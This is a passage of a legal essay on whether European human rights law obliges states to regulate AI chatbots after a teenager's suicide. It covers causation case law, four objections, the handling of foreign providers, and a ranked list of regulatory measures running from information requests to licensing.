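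She makes a similar complaint about knowledge. In the Ümraniye judgment, the Court first said that the authorities could not possibly have been unaware of the danger, and then that they "knew or ought to have known" of it. A reader cannot tell whether Turkey lost for ignoring what it knew or for failing to find out. For a government that has never investigated chatbots, this is the most important distinction.

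Stoyanova (2025), in *Causation*, examined the Court's judgments of 2023 and 2024 on these duties under Articles 2, 3 and 8. She concludes that when the judges discuss causation, they are really deciding whether a duty exists and what it requires. She thinks they cite scientific studies partly to avoid seeming to invent obligations after the event. If she is right, evidence about chatbots will not settle Nora's case by itself, because the judges must first decide how far a state should intervene in private conversations.

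The results may still be right despite this criticism. Stoyanova (2024), in *Validity Foundation on behalf of T.J. v Hungary*, raised questions about causation in a case over a death in a care home but called the outcome very reasonable. Stoyanova (2026), in *Causation and Breach of Positive Obligations under the ECHR*, partly defends the Court. She argues that a state's responsibility under the Convention is not shaped by the idea behind ordinary civil liability, which looks back and makes one person repair the harm done to another. A looser causal link between the state's failure and the harm is easier to justify if a judgment is mainly meant to make the state protect people in future.

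A loose test can also hurt a state that has passed a law but not enforced it. In *I. v. Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues had read her medical records. Nobody could prove it, because the hospital kept no log of who had opened them. The Court still found against Finland because the record system broke Finnish law. By the same reasoning, a government that requires chatbot companies to adopt crisis procedures but never checks them could be easier to sue than one still drafting its rules. That would discourage governments from legislating, though the Court could reduce this effect by also condemning long delays.

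### Four objections

The framework duty covers chatbots even though most conversations with them are harmless. A government could object that the duty was designed for waste tips and firearms, but the Court has also found breaches in settings that are usually safe. Most building sites do not cause children's deaths, but in *Cevrioğlu v. Turkey* (2016), a boy drowned in a water-filled pit beside a building under construction. The Court accepted that the person responsible for the site bore the primary responsibility, and still found Turkey in breach because it had not enforced an effective system of inspection. Ireland also lost a case over a school, although schools are not dangerous by nature. The harmlessness of most conversations is a reason not to regulate every chatbot like a chemical plant, but it does not remove the duty.

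The most serious objection is that chatbots may also save lives, because nobody knows their overall effect on suicides. This possibility is a reason to choose measures carefully and test them, but it does not excuse a state from examining the product, just as the lives that hospitals save do not excuse it from regulating hospitals. A state that relied on this objection would also need some evidence for it, and the easiest way to get that evidence is to collect the data that Nora's parents say it should have demanded.

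Nora confided in the chatbot voluntarily, and the Court takes a victim's own conduct into account, especially when an adult knowingly takes a risk. It seldom criticises states over sports accidents. The parents can rely less on *O'Keeffe* here than elsewhere, since Irish children had no realistic alternative to their local school and Nora could have closed the app. But she was a minor in a crisis, and a person in that state does not weigh risks as a climber does. In *Iliya Petrov v. Bulgaria* (2012), a boy suffered a severe electric shock after entering a transformer. The Court thought him very unwise but treated the authorities' poor control over the transformers' safety as decisive.

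A government that says Nora should have recognised the danger will also find it hard to argue that its own experts could not have done so. Malta argued that shipyard workers must have known the dangers of asbestos, while insisting that it had not known them itself, and the Court remarked on the contradiction. The state's position improves if it warned the public. Stoyanova notes that a state is less likely to be in breach if people had the information to judge a risk, as when Turkey put up signs around a mined military zone.

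The last objection is that regulation harms privacy and free speech. The Telegram ruling and the Russian case about social network groups show that this objection can defeat a badly designed law, but its strength depends on the measure. Statistics and tests don't disclose information about identifiable people or restrict what anyone can say. Alerts are different, because many young people tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. If Nora had known that the company might contact her parents, she might have said nothing, and there would have been no warning at all. That risk falls on the people the rule is meant to protect, which is a good reason to reserve alerts for imminent danger.

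### A foreign company and the right to complain

The company's location does not prevent a claim. A state owes Convention rights to people within its jurisdiction, which normally means its territory, and Nora lived there. Although the chatbot ran on a server in America, her parents would complain about what their own state failed to do.

What a state could reasonably have done depends partly on whether the provider is abroad. The provider of the suicide forum did not pay Ofcom's fine, and the provider of a small companion app might not pay one either. A large company with European subscribers, business customers and offices has much more to lose by ignoring a regulator, and Italy's action against Replika shows that a regulator can act against even a small American firm. A member of the European Union may also argue that EU law restricts the rules it can pass. However, the Court holds states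 responsible for whatever EU law leaves to their choice, and a health ministry can commission a test without EU approval.

If the company's regional headquarters are in another European state, her parents could not easily sue that state. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), the Grand Chamber refused to hear climate claims by young people in Portugal against other European states, because the young people were not within those states' jurisdiction.

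As close relatives, the parents may apply to the European Court of Human Rights themselves. It is harder to bring a case for an isolated adult with no family, who may be the kind of user most attached to a chatbot. In *Validity Foundation on behalf of T.J. v. Hungary* (2024), the Court allowed an organisation to bring a case for a woman who had died in a care home. According to the Court's summary, the authorities were fully aware of the neglect and of the particular risk she faced. A charity might use this precedent for a named person who had died with nobody to act for them, but it would still have to show why an exception was justified.

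### What the duty could require

The measures below run from the least demanding to the most demanding:

1. Ask companies for information, commission tests of their products and include chatbots in surveys of patients and young people.
2. Publish what this shows, with warnings for families, schools and doctors.
3. Make companies preserve a dead user's conversations and give them to investigators, and let families sue with access to the evidence.
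4. Require regular reports on how often systems detect a crisis, how often they are wrong and what happens next.
5. Require a working crisis procedure, with independent testing before release and after major changes.
6. Require age checks and stronger default protection for children.
7. Require human review of the most serious flags, with an alert to relatives or emergency services when death seems imminent.
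8. Make companies obtain a licence, and suspend products that fail.

Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, and his adviser Vogelezang favour measures well up this list. Their paper *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* (2026) calls for a binding duty to anticipate and prevent foreseeable harm, with stricter obligations towards children and people in crisis. Their claim that nobody is legally responsible for what a chatbot says goes too far, because the new Product Liability Directive covers software. But the directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it would hardly help the parents of a girl who died six days after that date.

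In March 2023 a state that had heard of the Belgian death could reasonably have started with the first measure, and Article 2 probably did not oblige it to do more. By October 2025 the first two measures were cheap, lawful and clearly justified. By December 2026 the evidence supported the first five, although a state could choose a different combination that protected users equally well. The sixth is a reasonable policy that laws other than Article 2 may require.

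The last two measures depend on facts that nobody has yet established. A court would want to know how many alerts would be false, how many young people would stop confiding, and whether a licensing body could judge a product that its maker changes every few months. Until researchers answer those questions, a state that rejected both measures would have a strong defence, even against parents as sympathetic as Nora's.
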